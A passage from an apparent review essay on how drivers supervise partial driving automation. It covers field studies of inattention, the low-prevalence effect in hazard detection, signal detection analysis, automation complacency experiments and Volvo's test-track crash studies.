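If trouble-free driving makes people less watchful, their attention should decline as they get used to the automation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, tested this with MIT by lending Volvo S90s to ten drivers for four weeks. The cars had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system with which drivers are supposed to keep hold of the wheel. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reports that after a month, drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of inattention as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. These figures were corrected after the researchers found errors in how they had coded the video.

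*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) extended the study to 29 drivers in three groups. The table shows the share of driving time the drivers spent on distractions such as using a phone, adjusting the car's controls, eating or grooming.

| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
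| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

Groups A and B were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist than when driving by hand, and later more distracted. Group C was distracted for about a third of its time with Pilot Assist from the start. The pattern is plausible, but the later figures come from very little driving with Pilot Assist, one hour in group A and about 36 minutes in group B. The increase in group A's total distraction was not statistically significant.

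The study also came close, by accident, to testing what happens when handoffs become rarer. Between groups A and B, Volvo dealers updated the cars' software during routine servicing. A researcher who tried the new version found that the automated steering stayed on in places where it used to drop out, such as in tunnels and on curves. Group B finished with more distraction than group A, as the argument predicts. But group B almost never let go of the wheel, whereas group A's hands-off time rose from 0.5% to 6.2%. Group C's cars had another update, with stronger warnings to hold the wheel. Its drivers also received training that stressed the system's benefits, and they drove more than twice as far. The study had too many differences between groups and too few drivers to isolate the effect of the software.

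A study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a charity linked to American motoring clubs, had a better comparison. In *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior*, Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023) followed people who had never used Level 2 systems as they commuted in cars equipped with them for six to eight weeks. The 30 drivers, aged 18 to 55, used five models of car (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2023). Once a week they had to drive without the automation, so the researchers could see whether their habits changed in manual driving too.

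Drivers did more things unrelated to driving as the weeks went by, but the researchers found no sign that the increase depended on whether the automation was on. The drivers may simply have become comfortable in the car. This is a reason to be careful with the IIHS results, although group B became more distracted with Pilot Assist and less distracted in manual driving. Other measures suggest that drivers supervised the automation less closely. The cars issued more warnings as drivers gained experience, and drivers reported being more comfortable letting their minds wander.

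Strayer and colleagues also tested the drivers on the motorway before and after the weeks of commuting. The drivers responded to a repeated signal while driving, and the researchers used their performance to estimate their attention to the road. At first, drivers seemed to pay more attention to the road with the automation on than when driving by hand. After the weeks of practice, their attention with the automation on had declined, but only on the easier stretch of motorway. Recordings of brain activity showed no decline in attention with the automation on.

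Together, the two projects make it likely that drivers lose some attention, but how much and why are uncertain. However, the projects measured the effect of time spent with a system rather than the effect of rarer handoffs, and a driver can grow careless in a month even if the car hands over every day.

### How takeovers turned out

Most of these studies recorded when drivers took over but not how well they drove afterwards. Gershon and colleagues, for example, stopped timing when the driver resumed steering. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* cites an average of one accident for every 178 disengagements in the Californian data. However, the people taking over were safety drivers, and an accident count leaves out takeovers that went badly but didn't cause an accident.

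*Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* (Russell, Blanco and colleagues, 2018) reports how drivers responded to takeover requests. Working for the American road safety regulator, the researchers lent ten cars of five models to 120 drivers for four weeks each. The drivers covered 70,384 miles with both steering and speed automated. The researchers sampled 449 takeover requests, which were usually prompts to hold the wheel or steer. In 118 of these, the driver's hands were off the wheel, and the average reaction time was 0.94 seconds. A few drivers responded slowly or not at all, but the video showed them watching the road and deliberately testing how long the system would continue.

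There were five minor crashes and 66 near-crashes in all the driving, and none involved a takeover request. The researchers also found no statistical link between the rate of these events and the use of automation. These results are reassuring about routine requests, but they don't rule out rare failures. Even if the 449 requests were independent, the absence of crashes and near-crashes among them would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 150 requests. The requests also don't cover silent failures, in which the automation fails without issuing a request.

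Drivers also chose when to use the automation. Russell and colleagues found that drivers were less likely to switch it on in heavy traffic, in rain and away from major motorways, and Strayer and colleagues found that drivers used it less when driving was more demanding. Many of the hardest handoffs therefore never happened, because a cautious driver was already in control. For the same reason, a simple comparison of crash rates with the automation on and off would make the automation look safer than it is.

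Randomly assigning trips to be automated or manual would address that bias, but handoffs would still be scarce. Russell and colleagues recorded 70,384 automated miles. At the hypothetical car C's rate of one handoff per 100,000 miles, that distance would have produced less than one handoff on average.

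## Laboratory experiments on missing rare hazards

Unexpected handoffs are rare on the road, but in a laboratory researchers can set an event's prevalence, the share of occasions on which it is present, and count how often people miss it. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues found that people searching images for a target miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Radiologists had raised the problem earlier, but Wolfe's team were the first specialists in visual perception to study it, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

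In a typical experiment, people look through hundreds of images and press one key if the target is present and another if it is absent. The researchers change only the share of images that contain a target. Lowering that share can raise the miss rate from 10% to 30% or 40%, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues' (2026) meta-analysis of 29 publications, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*.

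People seem to miss rare targets because they give up each search sooner and want more evidence before they call something a target. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) cites an eye-tracking study in which 76% of misses happened because people never looked at the target. Giving up early matters less in driving because drivers have no "absent" key to press to end the search.

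The effect can be very large when targets are extremely rare. In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. Players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

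Expertise and high stakes do not remove the effect. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that specialists missed 30% of cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, and 12% of the same cancers in a test where it was common. The specialists may have behaved differently in the test than in daily work, so prevalence may not explain the whole gap.

### Rare vehicles in a driving simulator

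In *Safety in numbers*, Beanland, Lenné and Underwood (2014) looked for the effect in a driving simulator. They asked 40 adults to drive and watch for buses and motorcycles. Half encountered many motorcycles and few buses, and the other half encountered the reverse.

APS's *Would Motorcyclists Be Safer If There Were More of Them?* (2014) describes an experiment in which motorcycles and buses were each common for one group of drivers and rare for the other. Drivers noticed each kind of vehicle sooner when it was common. They detected common motorcycles from an average of 51 metres farther away than rare ones, which gave them 3 more seconds at 60 km/h. For buses, the gain was 4.4 seconds. The difference cannot be due to buses being easier to see, because the comparison is between common and rare vehicles of the same kind.

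A three-second delay is longer than the average takeover time, so it could matter a great deal in an automation failure. But Beanland's drivers knew which two things to look for, unlike drivers supervising automation, who do not know what form the next failure will take.

### Hazards in dashcam clips

Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, used a much wider range of hazards. They collected dashcam videos in which a driver had to react to something such as a braking car, a pedestrian or an animal. They cut a 333-millisecond clip from each video, ending just before the driver's reaction became visible. They mixed these with clips of uneventful driving, and participants pressed a key to report whether each clip showed a hazard that would need a response.

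The researchers ran five online experiments with licensed drivers aged 20 to 35, using 16 people in each of the first four and 32 in the fifth. Every participant did one session with rarer hazards and one with more common hazards, on different days. In the first four experiments, hazards appeared in 20 of 500 clips (4%) in the first type of session and 220 of 440 (50%) in the second.

| Experiment | Feedback | Prevalence | Missed when rarer | Missed when more common |
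|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | After every clip | 4% and 50% | 39.7% | 18.2% |
| 2 | None after individual clips | 4% and 50% | 26.6% | 23.6% |
| 3 | Only after a missed hazard | 4% and 50% | 25.6% | 16.1% |
| 4 | After every clip, with a chance to change the answer first | 4% and 50% | 34.1% | 18.0% |
| 5 | After every clip | 1% and 10% | 56.9% | 36.6% |

In the first experiment, the share of hazards that participants missed was more than twice as high when hazards were rare. Participants also raised fewer false alarms, reporting a hazard in 1.4% of the harmless clips, compared with 8.6% in the 50% session. When the researchers used only the first 40 clips of the 50% session, which contained about 20 hazards, the miss rate was still 18.9%, so the small number of hazards in the rare session does not explain the difference in miss rates.

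In the second experiment, participants got no feedback on whether their answers were right, and the difference in misses was no longer statistically significant. Real drivers get no such feedback either, but Kosovicheva and colleagues suggest that they supply their own, for example by thinking "I did not need to brake". Automation could strengthen this kind of feedback. A driver who lets the car deal with a merging lorry sees within seconds that doing nothing was the right choice, and may see this thousands of times before meeting a situation where they need to act.

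The fourth experiment let people change their answers, to test whether they were pressing "no hazard" out of habit and noticing their mistake too late. They still missed far more of the rare hazards than of the common ones.

In the fifth experiment, the researchers told half of the participants about the effect and urged them to look for the rare hazards, reminding them that "if you don't find it often, you often don't find it". The warning brought no significant improvement. A modest benefit could have gone undetected, because each participant saw only five hazards in the 1% session, so a single miss changed their miss rate by 20 percentage points. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that a warning in the owner's manual would help much. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* cites evidence that expectations affect search differently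 depending on whether people form them from experience or from instructions.

Participants missed a larger share of hazards when hazards were rarer, but they would miss fewer in total over the same number of clips. At the miss rates in the fifth experiment, participants watching 1,000 clips would miss about 37 of 100 hazards at 10% prevalence and about 6 of 10 at 1%.

The Airport Scanner figures show that a steep enough rise in the miss rate could cancel the benefit of rarity. If players miss an item 8% of the time and it appears in 1% of bags, they overlook it 8 times in 10,000 bags. If they miss an item 73% of the time and it appears in 0.15% of bags, they overlook it about 11 times. These are not measured totals, since each average covers items of many different frequencies. The rare items may also have been harder to see.

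### Very dangerous hazards

Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, tested whether rarity also makes drivers more likely to miss very dangerous hazards, such as a car swerving into their lane. They reanalysed the five experiments using 48 other drivers' ratings of how dangerous the clips were, and divided the hazards into four groups from least to most dangerous. The table gives the percentage-point increase in the miss rate when hazards were rarer. An asterisk marks a result that was statistically significant after the researchers allowed for the number of tests.

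| Experiment | Least dangerous | Second group | Third group | Most dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: full feedback | 32* | 20* | 21* | 12* |
| 2: no feedback | 9 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 3: feedback on misses | 25* | 9 | 16* | 4 |
| 4: answers could be changed | 37* | 26* | 18* | 6 |
| 5: 1% and 10% prevalence | 20 | 16 | 36* | 12 |

People missed fewer of the most dangerous hazards overall, but with full feedback they still missed at least twice as large a share of them at 4% prevalence as at 50%. That is the only experiment in which the increase for the most dangerous group was significant. (For the third experiment, the paper's text describes no group as significant, although its table marks two.)

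The non-significant results are weak evidence that the effect was absent, because all 32 participants together saw only 160 hazards in the 1% session, or roughly 40 in each group. When Song and Wolfe analysed all the clips together, they found a significant effect in every experiment, including a small effect without feedback. Removing feedback therefore probably made the effect much weaker rather than eliminating it.

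When participants could change their answers, the increase for the most dangerous group was 6 points, significantly smaller than for the least dangerous group. Song and Wolfe suggest that some of the misses in this group were slips of the finger. A driver who makes a similar slip, such as pressing the wrong pedal, may have no time to correct it.

### Sensitivity and the response criterion

Signal detection theory distinguishes two reasons a person might miss rare hazards. The hazards may look less distinct from ordinary traffic, or the person may have become less willing to report them.

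Suppose each clip gives the viewer an impression of danger that can be scored as a number. Hazards usually score higher than harmless clips, but the scores overlap because a harmless shadow can look more alarming than a real hazard. The theory assumes that both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same spread. Sensitivity, or d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. At a d′ of 0, the viewer cannot tell hazards from harmless clips.

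The viewer reports a hazard only when the impression is above a cut-off. The response criterion, c, is the distance of this cut-off from the midpoint between the two averages. c is positive when the viewer leans towards "no hazard" and negative when the viewer leans towards "hazard".

Researchers calculate both numbers from the hit rate (the share of hazards that people report) and the false-alarm rate:

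d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, because half of the curve lies below its average, and z(84%) is about 1, because 84% of it lies below one standard deviation above the average. This table shows the calculation for the first dashcam experiment.

| | 50% prevalence | 4% prevalence |
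|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 81.8% | 60.3% |
| False-alarm rate | 8.6% | 1.4% |
| z(hit rate) | 0.908 | 0.261 |
| z(false-alarm rate) | −1.366 | −2.197 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.27 | 2.46 |
| Criterion, c | 0.23 | 0.97 |

Kosovicheva and colleagues report slightly different values (d′ of 2.31 and 2.53, c of 0.24 and 0.99) because they adjusted each participant's rates and then averaged the results. With both methods, sensitivity barely changed and the criterion roughly quadrupled. Participants could still tell hazards from harmless clips, but they needed stronger evidence before reporting a hazard.

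Other search tasks show the same pattern. Across 62 comparisons, Caruso and colleagues found a large average shift in the criterion (1.8 standard deviations) and no reliable change in sensitivity. The shift was larger when people received feedback after every trial, so many laboratory studies may overstate the shift in workplaces where people rarely learn of their mistakes. Small studies also tended to report larger shifts, possibly because journals were less likely to publish weak results.

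A shifted criterion is in some ways less worrying than lost sensitivity, because a driver who can still see the danger may respond to it if their expectations change. In the laboratory, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback can change those expectations. Clips lasting a third of a second cannot show whether drivers lose attention over a long drive, which is a different problem.

### When missing rare hazards is the best strategy

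Moving the criterion can be sensible. A viewer who wants to make as few errors as possible should report a hazard only when one is more likely than not. If π is the prevalence and x is the viewer's impression, the odds that a clip contains a hazard are:

[π / (1 − π)] × e^(d′ × (x − d′/2))

The first part is the odds before the viewer sees the clip, and the second is the strength of the evidence in it. The best cut-off is where the odds are even, so that the whole expression equals 1. Since d′/2 is the midpoint between the two averages, x − d′/2 is then the criterion, and solving for it gives:

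c = ln[(1 − π) / π] / d′

At 50% prevalence the best c is 0. As hazards become rarer, the best c rises, and even this ideal viewer misses a larger share of them. The table gives the predictions for a d′ of 2.5, along with the results of the first and fifth experiments.

| Prevalence | Best c | Predicted misses | Observed misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 11% | 18.2% |
| 10% | 0.88 | 36% | 36.6% |
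| 4% | 1.27 | 51% | 39.7% |
| 1% | 1.84 | 72% | 56.9% |

The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different participants, whose sensitivity was not exactly 2.5. But participants missed fewer of the rarest hazards than the ideal viewer would, so they were not unreasonably reluctant to report them.

Missing half of the hazards can be the best strategy for minimizing total errors. If 40 of 1,000 clips contain a hazard, a viewer who keeps the criterion c at 0 misses about 4 hazards and raises about 101 false alarms, for a total of about 105 errors. Raising c to 1.27 increases the misses to about 20 but reduces the false alarms to about 6, for a total of about 26 errors.

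This strategy is best only if a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, which they are not on the road. Braking needlessly usually causes only a brief delay, although it can cause a rear-end collision, while missing a hazard can kill. To account for this difference, the viewer multiplies (1 − π) / π by the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss before taking the logarithm. If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the best viewer at 1% prevalence misses only about 1.5% of hazards but reacts needlessly to 37% of harmless clips.

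Rarity can outweigh even this difference in how serious the two errors are. If only one clip in 100,000 contains a hazard, the best viewer, weighing the errors the same way, again misses about 72% of the hazards, because catching more would cause too many false alarms. Better sensitivity would reduce both misses and false alarms, and so would a system that reliably warned of failures.

People may also fail to weigh the consequences of their errors properly. Kosovicheva and colleagues cite earlier work in which rewards and penalties moved the criterion less than prevalence did. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that reward can reduce the low-prevalence effect, so consequences have some influence. These experiments did not test how far the fear of a crash would counteract the effect in a real car.

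### From clips to silent failures

When false takeover requests are uncommon, a driver who hears the chime can assume that something unusual is happening. The driver still has to find the roadworks or the stopped car, but strongly expects to find something. The low-prevalence effect therefore applies most directly to silent failures, in which the driver receives no request.

The dashcam experiments only partly match the task of supervising automation, which none of their participants did. Hazards were rare in the clips, but a driver using a Level 2 system often sees braking cars and merging lorries, and the automation handles nearly all of them. The rare event for that driver is a hazard that the car is failing to handle, so the driver has to judge the car's response as well as the scene. Better automation makes this event rarer without making traffic look calmer. Kosovicheva and colleagues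 suggest that semi-automated cars may create the kind of low-prevalence task that people do badly, but they leave open whether drivers will notice takeover situations on their own.

Drivers also usually see a hazard for longer than a third of a second. If a driver had an independent 56.9% chance of missing a hazard at each glance, the chance of missing it six times in a row, over two seconds, would be only about 3%. Real glances are not independent, because a driver who dismisses a drifting car once is likely to dismiss it again, but a hazard becomes more obvious as it gets closer. The effect on the road might therefore be mainly a delay, as it was in Beanland's simulator, though in a silent failure a delay can be as bad as a miss.

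Becker and colleagues tested whether the low-prevalence effect also occurs when people watch continuously. Participants watched letters and similar shapes drift across a screen for 24 minutes and pressed a key whenever they saw the target letter. There were no separate trials, no "absent" key and no feedback on accuracy. A comparison group searched still images. Across both groups, people detected 48.4% of targets when a target was present in 40% of the six-second periods, and 43.5% when it was present in 10%. The drop of about five points was similar for moving and still displays. This supports applying the low-prevalence effect to continuous monitoring, but suggests the effect is much smaller there than with the dashcam clips, at least for this modest change in prevalence.

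Hazards are far rarer on real roads than in any of these experiments. Song and Wolfe say that even at 1% prevalence, participants would see about ten hazards an hour, whereas a driver would probably have no collision or near-collision in that time. They therefore expect the effect to be stronger on the road, but say it might be weaker because drivers often see trouble developing, can slow down in advance, and have much more to lose. The experiments make it likely that rare silent failures are harder to notice in time, but none of them measures how likely drivers in real cars are to miss one.

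### Warnings that are sometimes wrong

If silent failures are the problem, carmakers could try to warn drivers of more of them. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026) tested how accurate such warnings need to be. In the first experiment, 46 drivers watched dashcam videos lasting one to five seconds, each containing a hazard, and reported as fast as possible whether the hazard was on the left or the right. In four fifths of the videos, three quick beeps sounded 0.5 or 0.25 seconds before the hazard began, as it began, or 0.1 seconds after. The other videos had no sound.

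All the warnings, including the late one, made drivers respond faster. The earliest warning saved about 400 milliseconds, or about 14 metres of travel at 130 km/h. It also reduced accuracy by about 3 percentage points, perhaps because drivers answered before they were sure. Drivers coped well with warnings that came at the wrong time or were sometimes missing, but they never heard a false one.

The second experiment added false warnings. Only half of the videos contained a hazard, and 48 new drivers had to report whether there was one before saying where it was. The presence or absence of a warning correctly indicated whether there was a hazard in 80% of videos for one group and 50% for the other, which made the warnings useless to the second group. Neither group detected hazards faster or more accurately with the warnings. The data on response times were about 12 times more likely if the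 warnings made no difference than if they did.

The difference between the experiments can't be attributed to the false warnings alone, because the task and the prevalence of hazards also changed. Participants in the second experiment were already right about 93% of the time, so warnings could not improve their accuracy much. They also heard at least 20 false warnings in a single session. Song and Wolfe cite simulator studies in which drivers heard eight or fewer, and some of those drivers kept responding to imperfect warnings. Distracted drivers might benefit more from warnings than these attentive participants did.

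A takeover request also requires more of the driver than a hazard warning does. Level 3 drivers know that the automation will not keep driving normally if they ignore a request, so they have a reason to respond even after several false requests. At Level 2, a driver can ignore a doubtful warning and see nothing happen, which makes the next one easier to ignore.

This problem grows as real failures become rarer. Suppose a system warns of 99% of the situations that need the driver and gives a false warning in 1% of those that do not. If one situation in 1,000 needs the driver, about one warning in 11 is genuine. If better automation reduces that to one in 10,000, only about one warning in 100 is genuine, even though the warning system's error rates are unchanged. To keep warnings equally believable, engineers would have to make false warnings about ten times rarer.

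## Experiments on supervising automation that rarely fails

The people who watched dashcam clips had no machine to supervise, but since the early 1990s other researchers have asked people to watch over an automated system that usually works and counted how many of its failures they notice. People tend to notice fewer when the system is more reliable. The reason is harder to establish, because making automation more reliable changes several things at once.

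### Failures in a simulated cockpit

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people operate a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Participants managed the fuel by hand and did a tracking task, which resembles steering, while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. Participants had to notice the malfunctions it missed.

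For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes with the routine, people in the constant condition detected substantially fewer of its failures than people in the variable condition. When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently however reliable the routine was, so the failures were easy enough to see. People missed them when other work competed for their attention.

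This experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of reliability than it may seem. It mainly compared constant with changing reliability, and some people in the constant group had automation that was consistently unreliable. May and colleagues (1993) varied the level of reliability and found that people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable. Even with the less reliable automation, they did worse than people who monitored without automation.

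Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, tested reliability closer to that of real equipment. Their participants also flew by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. As reliability rose, participants trusted the system more and monitored it less well, and at realistic levels of reliability their monitoring was severely impaired. Their monitoring also got worse as they gained experience with the system, and it was worse when the monitoring task was more complex.

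The paper grew out of Bailey's (2004) doctoral dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, in which people who reported more trust in automation were worse at monitoring it. Trust may have made them careless, or poor monitoring may have made them more trusting, since someone who overlooks half of a system's failures will think it more reliable than it is.

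Bailey and Scerbo also tested whether people would detect a single failure over three sessions. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) had earlier studied monitoring for a single failure, and later researchers cite their work as evidence of a first-failure effect, in which people respond very poorly to automation's first failure after a faultless period. A single failure is the closest laboratory equivalent to a driver's first unplanned handoff in years, but it gives only one result per person. If 20 out of 40 people detect the failure, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 65%. Adding failures would provide more data, but the failures would no longer be rare.

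### Rarity, time and trust

Suppose an automated system handles 100 events an hour. If it fails on 10% of them, the person watching will see the first failure after six minutes and nine successes, on average. If it fails on 1%, the first failure will come after an hour and 99 successes, on average. People who miss more failures in the second case might do so for any of the reasons in this table.

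| Explanation | Why people miss more failures | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity | They want stronger evidence before they treat something as a failure | Misses rise when failures are rarer, even if people have been watching for equally long |
| Time spent watching | Their attention fades | Misses rise during a session, even if failures stay equally common |
| Trust | They expect the automation to deal with the problem | People see the problem and still do not act |

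Psychologists call the decline in detection over a long watch the vigilance decrement. Complacency is their term for the tendency to monitor automation too little because it seems reliable. Researchers have often measured complacency by counting missed or late detections, but complacency measured this way cannot explain why detections were missed or late, because it only restates that they were.

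An experimenter can rule out time spent watching as the explanation by scheduling the failure for the same minute in every session. Time alone cannot explain the 1993 result, for example, because people in the constant and variable conditions had been watching for equally long. Rarity and trust are harder to separate, because the successes that make failures rare also give people good reason to trust the system. They are still different problems, since radiologists miss rare tumours without any automation to trust. A driver who trusts a car too much may see a hazard clearly and still leave the car to deal with it.

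### Watching for hazards during a 40-minute drive

In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton tested whether drivers became less vigilant during 40 minutes in a simulated self-driving car. The drivers' only task was to watch for hazards. They detected 30% fewer at the end of the drive than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving* (2018), and they reacted more slowly. People with nothing else to do had monitored very well in the 1993 flight simulation, but freeing drivers from other tasks may not be enough to keep them alert.

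Greenlee's team repeated the experiment in 2019 with 60 drivers, whose average age was about 20. The car travelled at 60 mph along a straight, foggy country road and passed a car waiting at a junction every two or four seconds. About one waiting car in 19 stuck out 38 cm into the driver's lane. The automation could not detect these cars, so the driver had to press a button on the steering wheel. Each waiting car was visible for only about a third of a second.

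Rice Magazine reported that even in the first ten minutes, drivers detected at best about 88% of the dangerous cars, and that their accuracy fell by 7% to 21% over the drive. Most of the decline came between the first and second ten-minute periods.

Dangerous cars were equally common throughout the 40 minutes, so the decline cannot be due to hazards becoming rarer during the drive. But they had been almost twice as common in a short practice session, and drivers may have needed time to adjust to the lower rate. That could explain why drivers became less willing to report a hazard as the drive went on, but not why they also became worse at telling dangerous cars from safe ones. In the dashcam experiments, rarity shifted the response criterion and left this ability almost unchanged, so watching for a long time seems to affect drivers differently than rarity does.

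Drivers who passed a waiting car every two seconds missed a larger share of the dangerous cars than drivers who passed a waiting car every four seconds, even though they encountered twice as many. Greenlee's team concluded that drivers lose vigilance because the task overloads them, and suggested remedies such as enforced breaks. Giving drivers more to do might work better if boredom were the cause.

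The evidence for overload is incomplete. The theory predicts that performance will decline faster on a busier drive, but the busier drive lowered performance overall without making the decline significantly steeper. Strayer and colleagues found that on real motorways, drivers' attention with the automation on declined after weeks of practice only on the easier stretch, which fits boredom better. Few real drives require someone to inspect a new object in fog every two seconds, so both accounts could be right for different roads.

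People can also lose vigilance when they drive manually. *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* (Greenlee, Delucia and Newton, 2024) compared the two and found a steeper decline with automation, so time spent on the road explains only part of the decline.

### Drivers who saw the obstacle and did not act

Researchers at Volvo Cars led by Trent Victor came closer to separating trust from attention. In three test-track experiments published in 2018, 106 Volvo employees supervised a car that followed another at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes of highly reliable driving, the car in front swerved around an obstacle in the lane, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag. That left drivers about three seconds to react, although they could have glimpsed the obstacle on a bend about ten seconds earlier.

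| Experiment | Drivers | Preparation and reminders | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Brief instructions, no reminders | Inflatable car; the test car braked by itself | 24 did not intervene |
| 2 | 16 | Two-page manual, reminders to watch the road | Drift into the next lane after 15 minutes | 6 did not intervene |
| 2 | The same 16 | The same | Rubbish bag after 30 minutes | 5 crashed |
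| 3 | 30 | Training, reminders to watch the road | Bag or inflatable car | 7 crashed |
| 3 | 30 | Training, reminders to watch the road and hold the wheel | Bag or inflatable car | 9 crashed |

In the first experiment, more than a third of the drivers at least once looked away from the road or closed their eyes for over eight seconds. One was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Only one driver steered before the automatic brakes came on.

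Victor's team then turned off the automatic braking and tried to improve the drivers' attention and knowledge. In the second experiment, reminders eliminated the very long glances. In the third, 30 minutes of training, usually in a classroom and days before the test, explained to drivers that the car would not detect objects on the road. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) in the second and third experiments crashed. Holding the wheel did not help, since 30% of the drivers reminded to do so crashed.

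Fifteen of the 21 drivers who crashed kept their eyes on the road throughout the last five seconds, so watching the road was clearly not enough to prevent a crash. Looking away still mattered, as six of the 16 drivers who crashed in the third experiment glanced away during those seconds, compared with three of the 44 who did not crash. In interviews, drivers who had crashed said that they had expected the car to brake or steer, or had realised too late that it would not. One had almost started to steer around the bag, then held back, thinking the car would do it.

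The drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, against 3.8 for the others. They gave these ratings after the event, which may have influenced their answers. Some may also have looked at the obstacle without taking it in. Several said they had not noticed it until the car in front swerved, although the video showed them facing it earlier.

The second experiment also provides a small test of whether one failure prepares a driver for the next. All 16 drivers had experienced the drift into the neighbouring lane before they reached the bag, yet 31% hit it. In the third experiment, where nothing had gone wrong beforehand, 27% crashed. The drivers in the second experiment may have regained their trust within 15 minutes, or learned only that the car sometimes drifts. Sixteen drivers are too few to rule out a useful benefit from experiencing the earlier failure.

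These crash rates may be higher than they would be on real roads, because the drivers knew they were in a study, a safety driver sat in the car, and the obstacles were soft. Two of the five people who hit the bag in the second experiment had deliberately chosen not to intervene. On the other hand, the drivers saw only half an hour of good driving, while an owner might see months of it. The experiments also had no comparison group with less reliable automation or driving by hand, so they show that drivers can trust reliable automation too much, but not how many of the crashes its reliability caused.

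### Silent steering failures

Volvo's drivers could see the obstacle, but when automation steers slightly wrongly, the only sign may be the car's slow drift. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) measured how quickly people notice and correct such errors. In their simulator, the automation steered around a bend for a few seconds and then, without warning, began to turn too much or too little. To take over the steering, the driver had to pull a paddle behind the wheel. Each 15-second trial contained an error, ranging from negligible to urgent.

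Drivers left the road in only nine trials, or 0.25%. They responded faster to severe failures than to gentle ones, but did not keep all the extra time that a gentle failure gave them. If T is the number of seconds the car would take to leave the lane without any correction, the average number of seconds left when the driver took over was:

time left = 0.33 + 0.36 × T

When T is 4.7 seconds, this gives a takeover after about 2.7 seconds, with 2 seconds left. Each additional second of T made drivers respond about 0.64 seconds later and increased the safety margin by only 0.36 seconds. Mole and colleagues suggest that drivers add up the visible error over time and act when the total is large enough, which takes longer when the error is small.

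In some trials, drivers also had to listen for target letters and count them. This task shortened the margin by about 0.1 seconds and probably made response times somewhat more variable. Drivers doing this task also turned the wheel about 12% less in equally urgent takeovers. About 61% of the variation in the margin came from differences between the same driver's responses to similar failures, and about 35% came from differences between drivers. Screening out slow drivers would therefore not eliminate slow responses.

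The drivers in these experiments were about as ready as they could be, because they knew that the automation would fail within seconds. In the 4.7-second example, a further delay of two seconds would use up the whole margin. Beanland's drivers took about three seconds longer to detect rare motorcycles than common ones. That was a different task, so the figure cannot simply be added to takeover times, but an even shorter delay would be enough to turn the successful takeover in this example into a failed one. Mole and colleagues' model predicts high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures, even without an allowance for rarity.

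### Recent work on drivers' awareness

Drivers may not realise that their readiness has declined. Downes (2025), in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, describes a simulator study at Macquarie University in which people drove about six kilometres with and without automation. With automation, they rated their awareness of the situation more highly but travelled farther before reacting to hazards, both predictable ones, such as a car with its indicator on, and surprises, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign. A driver who feels alert therefore has little reason to watch more closely.

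Showing drivers what the car has detected might help them notice when it has overlooked something. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested this with 48 drivers in a simulator. One display projected coloured boxes onto the view of the road, around every object the car had detected. Another drew the car's planned path, a third combined the two, and a comparison group had neither. Each driver went through six silent failures, in situations such as a pedestrian appearing from behind a parked car. In each failure, the hazard had no box around it, the planned path ran straight through it, or both.

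The boxes improved drivers' awareness the most, and the planned path increased their trust the most. Statistical analysis suggested that the displays improved takeovers by improving awareness. However, drivers rated their own awareness, and such self-ratings were misleading in the Macquarie study. Greater trust may not be a benefit, since the drivers who crashed on Volvo's test track reported high trust.

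Six failures in one session are also far more than an owner would expect. In a car that almost never fails to detect anything, the driver would have to notice one missing box after seeing boxes around thousands of cars and pedestrians. That is another search for a rare target, though it may be easier than judging from the road alone that the car has missed something.

### More automation and more reliable automation

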